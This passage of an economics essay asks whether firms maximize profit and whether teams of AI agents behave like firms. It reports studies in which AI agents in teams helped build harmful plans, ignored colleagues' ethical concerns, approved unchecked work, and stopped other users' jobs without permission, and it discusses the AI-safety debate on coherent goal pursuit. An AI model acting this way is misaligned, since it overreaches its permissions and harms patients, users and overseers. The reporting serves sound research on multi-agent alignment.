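*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top executives from firm to firm. Each had spent at least three years at two or more large US firms. After accounting for lasting differences between firms, the year, and changes in factors such as a firm's size and earnings, the study tested whether knowing who the managers were helped explain the remaining variation.

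When Bertrand and Schoar added managers' identities to their statistical model, the share of variation it explained, adjusted for the number of variables, rose from 25% to 36% for acquisitions, from 65% to 72% for dividends and from 72% to 77% for return on assets. If a manager's first firm made one more acquisition a year than expected, the manager's second firm made about half an acquisition more. There was no such link in the three years before the manager joined the second firm.

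Managers who made many acquisitions tended to spend less on research and new equipment, and their firms earned lower returns. Firms with large outside shareholders tended to have managers associated with higher returns. These patterns suggest that some management styles serve owners better than others, and that attentive owners can avoid the worse ones.

But boards don't hire at random, as Bertrand and Schoar stress. A board that has decided to buy other companies may look for an executive who has done it before. In 2013, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied firms whose chief executives had left for reasons such as death or illness. Those firms' policies changed no more than usual afterwards. Policies changed unusually often after other departures, which suggests that boards sometimes replace the chief executive because they want a new policy.

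Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, find that the identity of top managers also helps explain a firm's exposure to market-wide risks. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, offer an explanation for differences in style that doesn't require managers to have different goals. Suppose one chief executive is slightly better at design and another at cutting costs. If each has too little time for both and concentrates on what they do best, their firms may become very different, even though both want the highest profit.

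### Separating control on purpose

In Berle and Means's account, owners lost control as their shares became more widely spread. Some founders now separate control from ownership deliberately. The AI company Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

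According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), one special share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave.

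Someone who bought every share on offer still couldn't replace the board, so a takeover can't discipline the managers. The arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, as Popular AI notes, but it also concentrates power in a few people. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, investors who expect the founders to sacrifice profit will pay less for the shares, so the founders bear some of the cost. The founders and trustees can use their freedom to pursue a public purpose, but also to avoid difficult decisions or expand the company for its own sake.

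### One goal, several or none?

The evidence fits a mixture of goals better than any single replacement for profit. If Bertrand and Mullainathan's results are right, the average manager wanted peace and a larger office staff more than growth. But they also cite a 1989 study in which investors reacted worst to acquisitions by managers who owned little of their firm, which looks more like empire building. They suggest both findings can be true because managers who make acquisitions are more likely to be empire builders than managers in general.

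None of this research shows that managers lack stable goals. To show that, researchers would have to observe the same manager reversing a choice without having learned anything new, and annual company data are too coarse for this. Executives seem to carry patterns of behavior from one firm to another, which suggests some stability, but habits or special skills could explain these patterns just as well as goals could.

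A firm's goal may be less stable than its managers' goals. The executives in Bertrand and Schoar's study stayed at a firm for a little over five years on average. If one chief executive buys a business and the next sells it at a loss, each may have acted consistently, but the firm has reversed itself. The bicycle company did the same over the sunshade when its majority owner changed.

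## Do firms behave as if they were maximizing?

Few firms seem to make decisions by maximizing anything. They keep routines that no longer serve a purpose, and new chief executives undo their predecessors' work. Many economists accept this but still model firms as profit maximizers. They argue that competition removes firms whose profits fall far below the maximum, however they make decisions.

### The as-if argument

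In a 1950 article, the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An observer who knows this can predict where travelers will still be driving the next day, even though none of them planned their route. Similarly, firms that happen to cover their costs survive, and economists can study which conditions favor which firms. Alchian's claim was modest, since a firm only has to make a profit to survive, and its plan may be far from the best possible one.

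In 1953, Milton Friedman went further and argued that firms act as if they maximized their expected returns, because firms that act otherwise lose money and shrink, while the rest can expand. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that the player solves equations about angles, even though the player doesn't.

Sidney Winter asked in 1964 what would have to be true for competition to make firms behave as if they were maximizing. Firms must keep their decision rules long enough, because a firm that profits from one rule and then switches to another doesn't spread the first by growing. Profitable firms must want to expand and be able to. Some firm must already use the best rule, since competition can only select from rules that firms have tried. Conditions must also change slowly enough that the rule that was most profitable in the past is still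 a good one.

Even when these conditions hold, selection can be slow. Suppose firms that earn 10% a year own a tenth of an industry's capital, and firms that earn 8% own the rest. If they all reinvest everything, the more profitable firms need about 120 years to reach half of the industry. If the more profitable firms' owners take out a quarter of the profit and the others' owners take out nothing, the more profitable firms grow by only 7.5% a year and their share falls. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner proved in 1999 that, in their model, a firm that maximizes the value of its payments to its owners is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while one that holds back more money may survive forever.

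### Comparing a firm with itself

Hal Varian proposed a test in 1984 that requires no knowledge of how a firm decides. Let y be a firm's plan, with outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones, and let p be the list of prices. The firm's profit is then p·y, each quantity multiplied by its price and added up. The weak axiom of profit maximization requires that, for any two periods s and t,

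pₜ·yₜ ≥ pₜ·yₛ

In words, at the prices a firm faced when it chose a plan, that plan must earn at least as much as any plan the firm chose at another time.

Suppose the bicycle company can sell any number of bicycles at $400, and labor is its only cost. Plan A makes 20,000 bicycles with 200,000 hours of work, and plan B makes 24,000 with 260,000 hours.

| | Profit from A | Profit from B | Company's choice |
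|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, wage of $20 an hour | $4.00 million | $4.40 million | A |
| Year 2, wage of $32 an hour | $1.60 million | $1.28 million | B |

The company fails in both years. If it learned how to carry out plan B only in the second year, that would excuse the first choice. But it already knew plan A, so the second choice still cost it $320,000.

Adding the inequalities for the two years gives

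(p₁ − p₂)·(y₁ − y₂) ≥ 0

If only the wage changes, a profit maximizer therefore can't use more labor when labor becomes more expensive, as this company did.

A company can easily pass Varian's test without maximizing profit. The test compares a company only with itself, so one that chose plan B every year would pass, as would one that had never tried a much better plan C. A company that fails may still be coherent, since its managers may consistently want something other than profit. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a 2024 survey, explains that many models of utility maximization require only that choices contain no cycles of certain kinds. Varian's test is stricter in one respect, because it specifies what the firm should maximize.

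Farms suit these tests because no single farm can affect the price of wheat. Allen Featherstone and colleagues applied the tests to 289 Kansas farms in 1995 and found that the farms did not strictly maximize profit or even minimize costs. But farmers plant before they know the harvest or its price, so some of these failures may be due to bad weather. To learn how much profit firms miss, and why, researchers have to estimate what the firms could have earned.

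### One price for every store

In a 2019 article, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied pricing at US grocery, drugstore and discount chains. Using scanner data, they found that most chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers' incomes and local competition vary widely. They then estimated how strongly sales in each store respond to price.

If a 1% price increase reduces sales by ε%, the most profitable price is the cost multiplied by ε/(ε − 1). Suppose an item costs $6. A store where ε is 2.5 should charge $10, the same price the department store would get from its rule of dividing cost by 0.6. A store where ε is 4 should charge $8. If each store sells 1,000 units at $9, the chain earns $6,000. If it charged $10 in the first store and $8 in the second, it would earn about $6,280.

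DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million a year by not adjusting prices this way. Yet average prices differed between chains roughly as profit maximization would predict. The chains seemed to choose a sensible overall price level and then apply it too widely, much as firms apply one hurdle rate to divisions with different risks.

Charging the same price in every store looks like a consistent mistake, and people in the industry often mentioned inertia as a reason. But chains may also be saving effort, since estimating demand for thousands of products in every store is difficult and errors are costly. Or uniform pricing may not be a mistake. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports on a study of digital cameras in 1,600 local markets, which found that national prices can be more profitable than local ones under some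 kinds of competition. A chain that has to cut its price everywhere to undercut one local rival has less reason to start a price war.

Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, show that price uniformity varies across products within food categories. Even where a chain charges nearly the same price everywhere, shoppers in different cities face different price levels because the available chains and products differ.

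### Bidding for electricity

Power companies in Texas sell most of their electricity under contracts, but the grid operator also runs an auction to match supply and demand at short notice. The auction handled 2–5% of the state's electricity in the early 2000s. Each company submitted a schedule of how much it would raise or lower its output at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used the companies' production costs to work out the most profitable bids. They studied a weekday evening period between September 2001 and January 2003, and scored each company from 0% for staying out of the auction to 100% for the best bids possible with hindsight.

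Of the two largest companies, Reliant scored 79% and TXU scored 39%. Twenty-two of the 35 companies scored below 20%. Most of the low scorers asked too much for extra power and offered too little to cut back, so they rarely traded. On one evening, for example, Guadalupe Power Partners could adjust its output at a cost of $28 per megawatt-hour. It offered to produce more only if the price reached $33, and less only if the price fell to $11.

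Uncertainty about rivals' bids doesn't justify these bids. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule that assumes rivals will repeat their bids from three days earlier. It would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for bidding with perfect hindsight.

A trader told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. They conclude that small companies may have had too little at stake to justify the expense. This fits the general pattern well, since companies with more to sell did better, and municipal utilities did about as well as investor-owned ones of similar size. The explanation is less convincing for Guadalupe, which missed out on about $2,240 an hour in profit during the period studied. If the average hour of the year offered only a tenth as much, a trading desk that captured all of it would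 have paid for itself in a little over three years.

Guadalupe's bids that evening were still coherent. They would have made sense for a company that lost an extra $5 for each additional megawatt-hour it produced and an extra $17 for each one it cut. A consistent reluctance to trade can therefore explain the bids, even though that reluctance cost the company money.

The companies' bidding also cost the public money. In the auctions with enough data, mostly from the first six months, production cost 27% more than it would have if every company had bid its true costs. The less skillful companies' bids caused 81% of the excess, and the skillful companies' use of their market power, which usually worries regulators more, caused the rest.

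Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues returned to this market in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019), using a model in which companies differ in how far they reason about their rivals. The simplest bidders ignore other companies' strategies, the next assume that all rivals are simple, and so on. The researchers found that a company's size and its managers' education both affect how sophisticated its bidding is. In their simulations, a merger could lower production costs if it put a less skillful company's plants under a more skillful bidder, even though it left fewer competitors.

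### Fourth down

Professional football teams can't easily blame a lack of money or experience, as small power companies might, because they compete fiercely and face the same kind of decision many times a season. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick the ball, either to score three points or to push its opponents back. It can also try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponents take over where the play ends.

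Suppose a team is two yards from the end zone. A kick almost always earns three points. A touchdown is worth about seven points, and an attempt succeeds three times in seven, so trying for one also earns about three points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponents two yards from their own end zone, a much worse position than they would have after a score, so trying for the touchdown is better.

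Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, extended this reasoning to the whole field. The value of having the ball in one place depends on the value of the positions that may follow, so all the values must be calculated together. *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?*, an earlier version of the research, used nearly every regular-season game from 1998 to 2000. According to *Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*, the analysis favors trying for a first down at midfield with up to five yards to go, and even at a team's own ten-yard line with up to three yards to go. Early in games, teams kicked about nine times in ten when Romer's analysis favored trying.

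Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer had to estimate their chances mostly from third-down plays, which may differ. But the gap between teams' choices and the best ones is large, and nearly all the errors lean toward caution. The effort of working out the right choice doesn't explain this well, since a coach could carry the answers on a card. Coaches may have consistently misjudged the odds, or they may have avoided decisions that would get them blamed, which would be a conflict of aims between managers and owners. Teams have since become much more willing to go for it, which suggests that at least part of the caution was a mistake they could learn to correct.

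### Advice for textile factories

A firm can't choose a profitable practice it hasn't heard of. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this with large textile firms in India in *Does Management Matter?*. The experiment ran from 2008 to 2011 and included 17 firms, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Consultants examined all the plants and recommended changes, such as recording defects and tracking stocks of yarn. They then spent several more months helping 14 randomly chosen plants make the changes, while six others received only the examination.

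Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that received the full help. Innovation Growth Lab reports that defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at normal rates, so it would have paid for itself in around nine months. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few plants, but the firms also opened more plants within three years.

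Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had mostly lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would help. Going without the practices was a consistent mistake, and it looks like a sensible saving only from the point of view of the owners, who couldn't know what the advice was worth until they had tried it.

Competition hadn't removed the badly managed firms either. The 2011 version of the study points to limits on firms' entry and growth, and the published article to a shortage of managers' time. A better-managed firm couldn't take over its rivals' customers if its owners had nobody to run another factory. Higher profits don't spread a good rule unless the firm that uses it can grow, as Winter had warned.

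### How a large airline sets its fares

For *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2021), Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues had unusually close access to a large US airline's bookings, website searches, forecasts and pricing code, covering nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years. The airline's departments shared the goal of making money and used sophisticated tools, but together they set prices that no single profit maximizer would choose.

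One department plans the routes and assigns aircraft. The pricing department sets the possible fares for each route. The revenue management department forecasts how many people will buy at each fare. A computer program then combines these inputs to determine how many seats to sell at each fare.

The program extends a rule from 1972 for a flight with a low fare for early buyers and a high fare for late ones. Let r be the number of seats the airline holds back for late buyers, and F(r) the chance that no more than r of them will come. The airline should hold back seats until

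1 − F(r) = low fare / high fare

Suppose a plane has 100 seats and the fares are $200 and $400. The airline should keep holding back seats as long as each has at least an even chance of selling for $400. If late demand is equally likely to be above or below 30, it holds back 30 seats and offers 70 at the low fare.

With more than two fares, the airline's program compares each with an average of all the higher ones. It treats all future sales as if they would happen on a single day, even though it recalculates the next day. It also ignores competitors' prices and the chance that a customer will switch to another of the airline's flights. Solving the full problem is infeasible, since even the smallest flight has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of fares and seat allocations. The code had hardly changed in 25 years.

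The program makes another mistake when a plane has plenty of empty seats, because it then offers the lowest fare on the menu even if a higher one would bring in more revenue. Suppose 50 people would buy at $100 and 45 at $120. The higher fare brings in $5,400 instead of $5,000 and leaves more seats to sell later, but the program offers $100. By the revenue management department's own estimates, the lowest fare on the menu was too low in this way in 98% of cases. The pricing department didn't use those estimates when it drew up the menu.

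The revenue managers knew about the problem but had no authority over the menu, so they exaggerated their forecasts. If they raise the forecast in the example by 20%, the program holds back 36 seats instead of 30 and runs out of cheap seats sooner. Their forecasts exceeded actual sales by 15% on average, and by nearly 25% early in the selling period. The exaggeration reduced the share of flights priced too low from a potential 98% to 38%.

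Cyert and March expected departments to bias the information they pass on, usually because they want different things, but here the bias helps the whole company. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated travelers' demand on 39 routes where the airline had no nonstop rival and simulated what would happen if a department changed its behavior. In the table, 100 represents current results. A traveler's gain is the most the traveler would have paid minus the fare.

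| | Airline's revenue | Leisure travelers' gain | Business travelers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pricing department drops fares that seem too low | 95 | 60 | 99 |
| A single planner sets the best fares | 114 | 108 | 77 |

The pricing department would reduce revenue by correcting its menu, because it would be matching the menu to exaggerated forecasts. The revenue managers would also lose money if they stopped exaggerating their forecasts, and could gain less than 1% by exaggerating more. Each department is therefore doing about as well as it can, given what the other does. The bicycle company's two plants were stuck in the same way when each tested half of the change to disc brakes.

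The last row covers only routes with at most two flights a day, because the calculation is too large for the others. The 14% therefore measures the distance from an ideal more than the money the airline could easily collect. A single planner would charge early bookers less and late bookers more, leaving travelers and the airline together about 6% worse off. So the airline's failure to maximize is not a loss to society.

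The study contains all three kinds of failure. Using a simple program is a sensible shortcut, since nobody can solve the full problem. Leaving out competitors and other flights is a consistent mistake, or at least a consistent simplification. The departments are inconsistent with each other, because they act on different beliefs about how many people will buy at a given price. The published version (2024) concludes that a model of the firm as a single decision-maker doesn't describe the airline's pricing well.

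Competition doesn't seem to correct the problem. Fares that were too low by the airline's own estimates were more common on routes with nonstop competitors. Job advertisements show that all the major US airlines divide the work the same way, as do many hotels, cruise lines and car rental companies. If every rival uses a similar method, none of them loses customers to a firm with a better one. Walsh (2023), in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, reports that some airlines are experimenting with many more fares per flight, which would narrow the gaps between one fare and the next (sometimes more than $100) but wouldn't by itself make the departments agree.

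### Where firms come close

Firms come closest to maximizing when a decision is worth a lot to them, recurs often and produces a result they can measure. Reliant's bids met all three conditions. Firms improve with practice, but slowly. The Texas companies' scores rose by about three percentage points every 100 days. Several of the companies told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check how well they had bid. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite a study of a deregulated British electricity market where standard theory could explain companies' bids after three to four years. They add that the theory doesn't apply to auctions that are rare or follow a major shock, because bidders haven't had time to learn what their rivals will do.

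Firms do worse when they can't see what they are missing, as in the Indian factories, or when an improvement requires several departments to change at once. Outright inconsistency is harder to find than lost profit. The football coaches and the retail chains lost money in much the same way each time, so an economist could describe their choices as maximizing something other than profit. The airline is the clearest exception, because its departments each made sensible choices that were inconsistent with one another.

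## Do the same methods work when the members are AI models?

The airline divides its pricing among departments because nobody could solve the whole problem at once. Software developers now divide work among AI agents for similar reasons, and they often copy a company's structure, with managers, specialists and reviewers. Researchers can run such a team hundreds of times and change one rule at a time, which they could never do with an airline.

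Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. The model writes an answer by repeatedly picking the next word at random from the likely ones, so the same request can produce different answers. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a role, tools for tasks such as editing files and sending messages, and a program that returns the result of each action to the model until the model stops acting. The agent can use only its context, the text it has received or written during the task. Two agents that run on the same model therefore work from different information unless they exchange messages or read the same files.

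### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the division of labor to an extreme. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and almost never more.

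Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent. It received a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. At least three copies answered each step, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If each copy is right with probability p, and all wrong copies give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

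pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. Suppose each copy is wrong once in 500 steps. A single copy per step would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a required lead of two votes, the chance of finishing without a mistake is only 1.5%, but with a lead of three it is 99.2%. The real system ran on a small, cheap model and got every move right.

Voting relies on the copies making different mistakes. In a trial, two runs over the same 10,000 steps never went wrong on the same step. But in the full run, when the researchers counted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than if their errors had been independent. The researchers took such answers as a sign that the model was confused, so the system discarded them and drew new ones, though one step still took 18 rounds.

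The puzzle suits this method unusually well because an agent needs to know where the disks are now but not how they got there, and every step has one right answer. The researchers also gave the agents the strategy. Most work doesn't come divided into such steps, so someone first has to find a good way to divide it.

### When a team beats one agent

On ordinary tasks, the advantage of a team is much less clear. *PACE* (2026) pools many experiments. Teams did better in 37% of 358 comparisons with a single agent that answered once, and in 24% of 360 comparisons with a single model that could produce several answers. The average differences were small. In one of the studies, teams did well at financial research that agents could do in parallel, and badly at software and planning tasks in which each step depended on the last. In another, teams did better than a single agent when the limit on reasoning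 was too low for each agent to finish, but lost this advantage when the limit was higher.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. The team performed only as well as the single agent, even with two to three times as much computing.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes the theoretical arguments for using a single agent and for using a team. Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent makes better use of the same amount of reasoning, because information can get lost whenever one agent summarizes its work for another. Other researchers have proved, under different assumptions, that a team's relative advantage grows as a task gets longer and broader. Both can be right, because the better choice depends on the task. Simon's case for dividing a decision also applied only when the decision was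 too large for one mind and its parts had little effect on one another.

### A writer, a checker and a critic

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) argues that structure can make a group of AI agents reliable even if its members aren't, as it does in human institutions. Waites built a system that writes short documents. An agent called the Composer drafts a text from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources. If the score is below 85, the draft goes back to the Composer with comments. Four other agents handle users' requests, assign work, file documents and shorten long message histories.

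The Critic is deliberately kept from seeing the sources, because a reviewer who knows that the evidence exists may accept a passage that would not convince a reader who doesn't. A company can ask a reviewer not to look at the sources, but the Critic can't look at them because its software has no function for retrieving them.

The system completed 69% of 474 tasks, at an average cost of 29 cents each in model fees. The Corroborator judged 733 documents and rejected 52% of them for containing at least one unsupported claim. It rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own memory, one of them because it described a one-time event as routine. In the 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points from the first draft to the last.

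In one case, a user asked for a review of the themes in a body of research, but the only source was a list of search results with titles, authors and snippets.

| Draft | What the Composer did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and frameworks | Corroborator rejected it |
| 2 | Pointed out the problem and asked for clarification | Corroborator rejected it |
| 3 | Turned the search results into a bibliography | Critic gave it 28 |
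| 4 | Refused to invent a review and offered four alternatives | Critic gave it 85 |
| 5 | Added ways to prevent the problem | Critic gave it 92 |

Waites attributes the honest refusal to the feedback between the agents and says nobody had instructed the system to refuse, but the Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication. The system also had access to theories about institutional design during this task, though Waites reports similar behavior in an earlier case without them.

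The study had no control condition, such as a single agent that did all the jobs or a Critic that could see the sources but was told to ignore them. All the agents ran on one family of models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5, and people supervised the work. The system wrote the paper about itself under Waites's direction, as the paper explains at the start.

The scores are weak evidence too, because they come from inside the system. A project keeps going until the Critic gives it 85, so scores in finished projects are bound to rise. A checker that tossed a coin would reject about half the documents, so random verdicts could also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites takes as a sign of real quality control. People would have to compare the Corroborator's verdicts with the sources to find out how often it was right. Waites presents the results as a reason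 to run controlled experiments.

### When safety is someone else's job

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics, such as raising a bank's profits from loans. On average, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than a single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics.

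Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, contributed to harmful plans without considering the ethics. When other agents emailed concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. The bicycle company's purchasing department made a similar mistake when it bought cheap chains and the repairs were charged to another budget.

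The gap depended on the model. With a newer version, Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in one of the two software tasks, but not in the other software task. Shen and colleagues found no such overall gap in two OpenAI models.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost of care to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving lives. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the required 27 would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

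Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. So how the work is divided can greatly change the tradeoff a model makes, and the model's general ability doesn't predict the size of the change.

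Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does less about a problem because someone else might deal with it. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, whether any had noticed that it missed patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. They then estimated how each arrangement would compare with an ordinary team if all three had happened equally often in both.

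| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | The same, after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

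The three behaviors account for most of the single agent's advantage. The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Telling all eight that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did peer review, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The document, in which the manager set out safety requirements, seemed to make each programmer more cautious but didn't lead to more testing. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought the teams back to the single agents' level in this task.

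The statistical adjustment can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. In the news experiment, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, and all the models came from Anthropic. The safety lead is stronger evidence, because the researchers added that role themselves and then saw more testing and safer programs.

Missing checks are a common problem in AI teams. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 catalogue by Mert Cemri and colleagues that groups these teams' failures into flawed system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and gaps in checking the result.

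### Agents that serve different people

The agents in these teams shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each worked for a different user but drew on a shared resource, more like the members of Cyert and March's coalition. They compared these groups with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users.

In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding a team lead helped at every group size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better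 than the coordinator.

In another setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. An agent could fit one in only by moving a routine appointment, but agents often offered a later day or a place on a waiting list instead. A written procedure required agents to keep urgent patients at the clinic, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. This raised the success rate from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators had succeeded 84% and 74% of the time, but they didn't have these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better.

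### How agents differ from employees

Copies of one model are more likely than human colleagues to make the same choice at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could handle six jobs per round and the smaller could handle two, so the group could have finished in two rounds. After each round, every agent saw how many requests each server had received and how many had succeeded. With one OpenAI model, all 16 agents chose the larger server, then the ten it turned away all switched to the smaller one, and then the eight still waiting all went back to the larger one, so the work took four rounds. When the researchers hid the shared figures, the agents made more varied choices and completed jobs sooner.

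Drivers who hear the same traffic report may also crowd onto one road, but they are unlikely to all do so. In a related test, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, with no instructions about how to use it. With two of the models, this was enough to spread the agents across the servers.

Mixing models from different developers may not prevent shared errors. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents kept using new words, but the range of meanings stayed narrower than in Reddit discussions on matching topics. Mixing model families didn't reliably widen it, and neither did any other change the researchers tried. However, a single model talking to itself showed a similar pattern, and aimless conversation is very different from checking a document.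 Reviewers that run on different models and never see one another's verdicts might still make different mistakes.

Software can enforce rules that a company could only ask its staff to follow. The Critic's missing access to sources is one example. Paliskara and colleagues tested another in groups where several people's agents shared a food order or a booking. One user made a special request, but the agent placing the order often did so before reading the message about it. Written rules against ordering too early helped somewhat. The researchers also reran groups that had ignored the request. With Opus 5, 46% of these groups honored it when rerun without changes, and 47% did when only a lead could place the order. The share rose to 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

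Agents also have no careers to protect. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write code together have no objectives beyond the shared goal. If so, a reviewer doesn't risk a promotion by rejecting a colleague's work. But this argument is about how such systems are built, and the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study still approved work they should have questioned. Evidently, reviewers can check poorly for reasons other than career worries.

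Conflicts of interest return when agents represent different people. In the computing experiment, agents running on OpenAI's models and on the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Competition between users could make this worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for games in which selfishness benefits individuals but harms the group. They then simulated users who copied the choices of more successful users. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly.

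The last difference is that models are cheap to copy. A firm can't duplicate its best engineer, but it can run a thousand copies of a model and shut them down an hour later. Waites's system drafted, checked and revised a whole document for 29 cents, so cost is rarely a reason to forgo another opinion. But that opinion may add little if the new copy repeats the others' mistakes.

Large teams can still require a lot of computation, because every message adds to the text that other agents must process. Running each of 74 test scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A new copy of a model also starts without any experience of the job. In Waites's system, individual agents remember nothing from one project to the next, so the organization has to keep what it learns in its files.

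## Could procedure turn inconsistent models into a coherent agent?

A system whose files outlast its agents might also keep a goal that no single agent keeps for long. This possibility matters in a debate about AI safety. Many researchers worry that a very capable AI system will single-mindedly pursue a goal its makers never intended. Skeptics reply that AI models are too inconsistent to pursue any goal that way. Firms suggest an answer to the skeptics:

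1. Firms act more coherently than some of their members.
2. The added coherence comes from their structure.
3. The inconsistency of individual models therefore doesn't limit the coherence of a system built from them.

The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. They show only that inconsistent members don't rule out a coherent whole. Whether a particular system is coherent depends on how its models are inconsistent and on whether its procedures can correct those inconsistencies.

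### Ranking the hot messes

The debate began in 2023 with a small survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and organizations. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, including organizations, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that a superhuman AI would more likely be a "hot mess" than relentlessly pursue the wrong goal.

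The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. This may be partly because the instructions combined two questions, how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A large company may have hundreds of goals without working against itself. The list of organizations could also have made intelligence and coherence seem to conflict. If an organization has to be either intelligent or coherent to become well known, the two qualities will seem to conflict among famous organizations even if they are unrelated in general.

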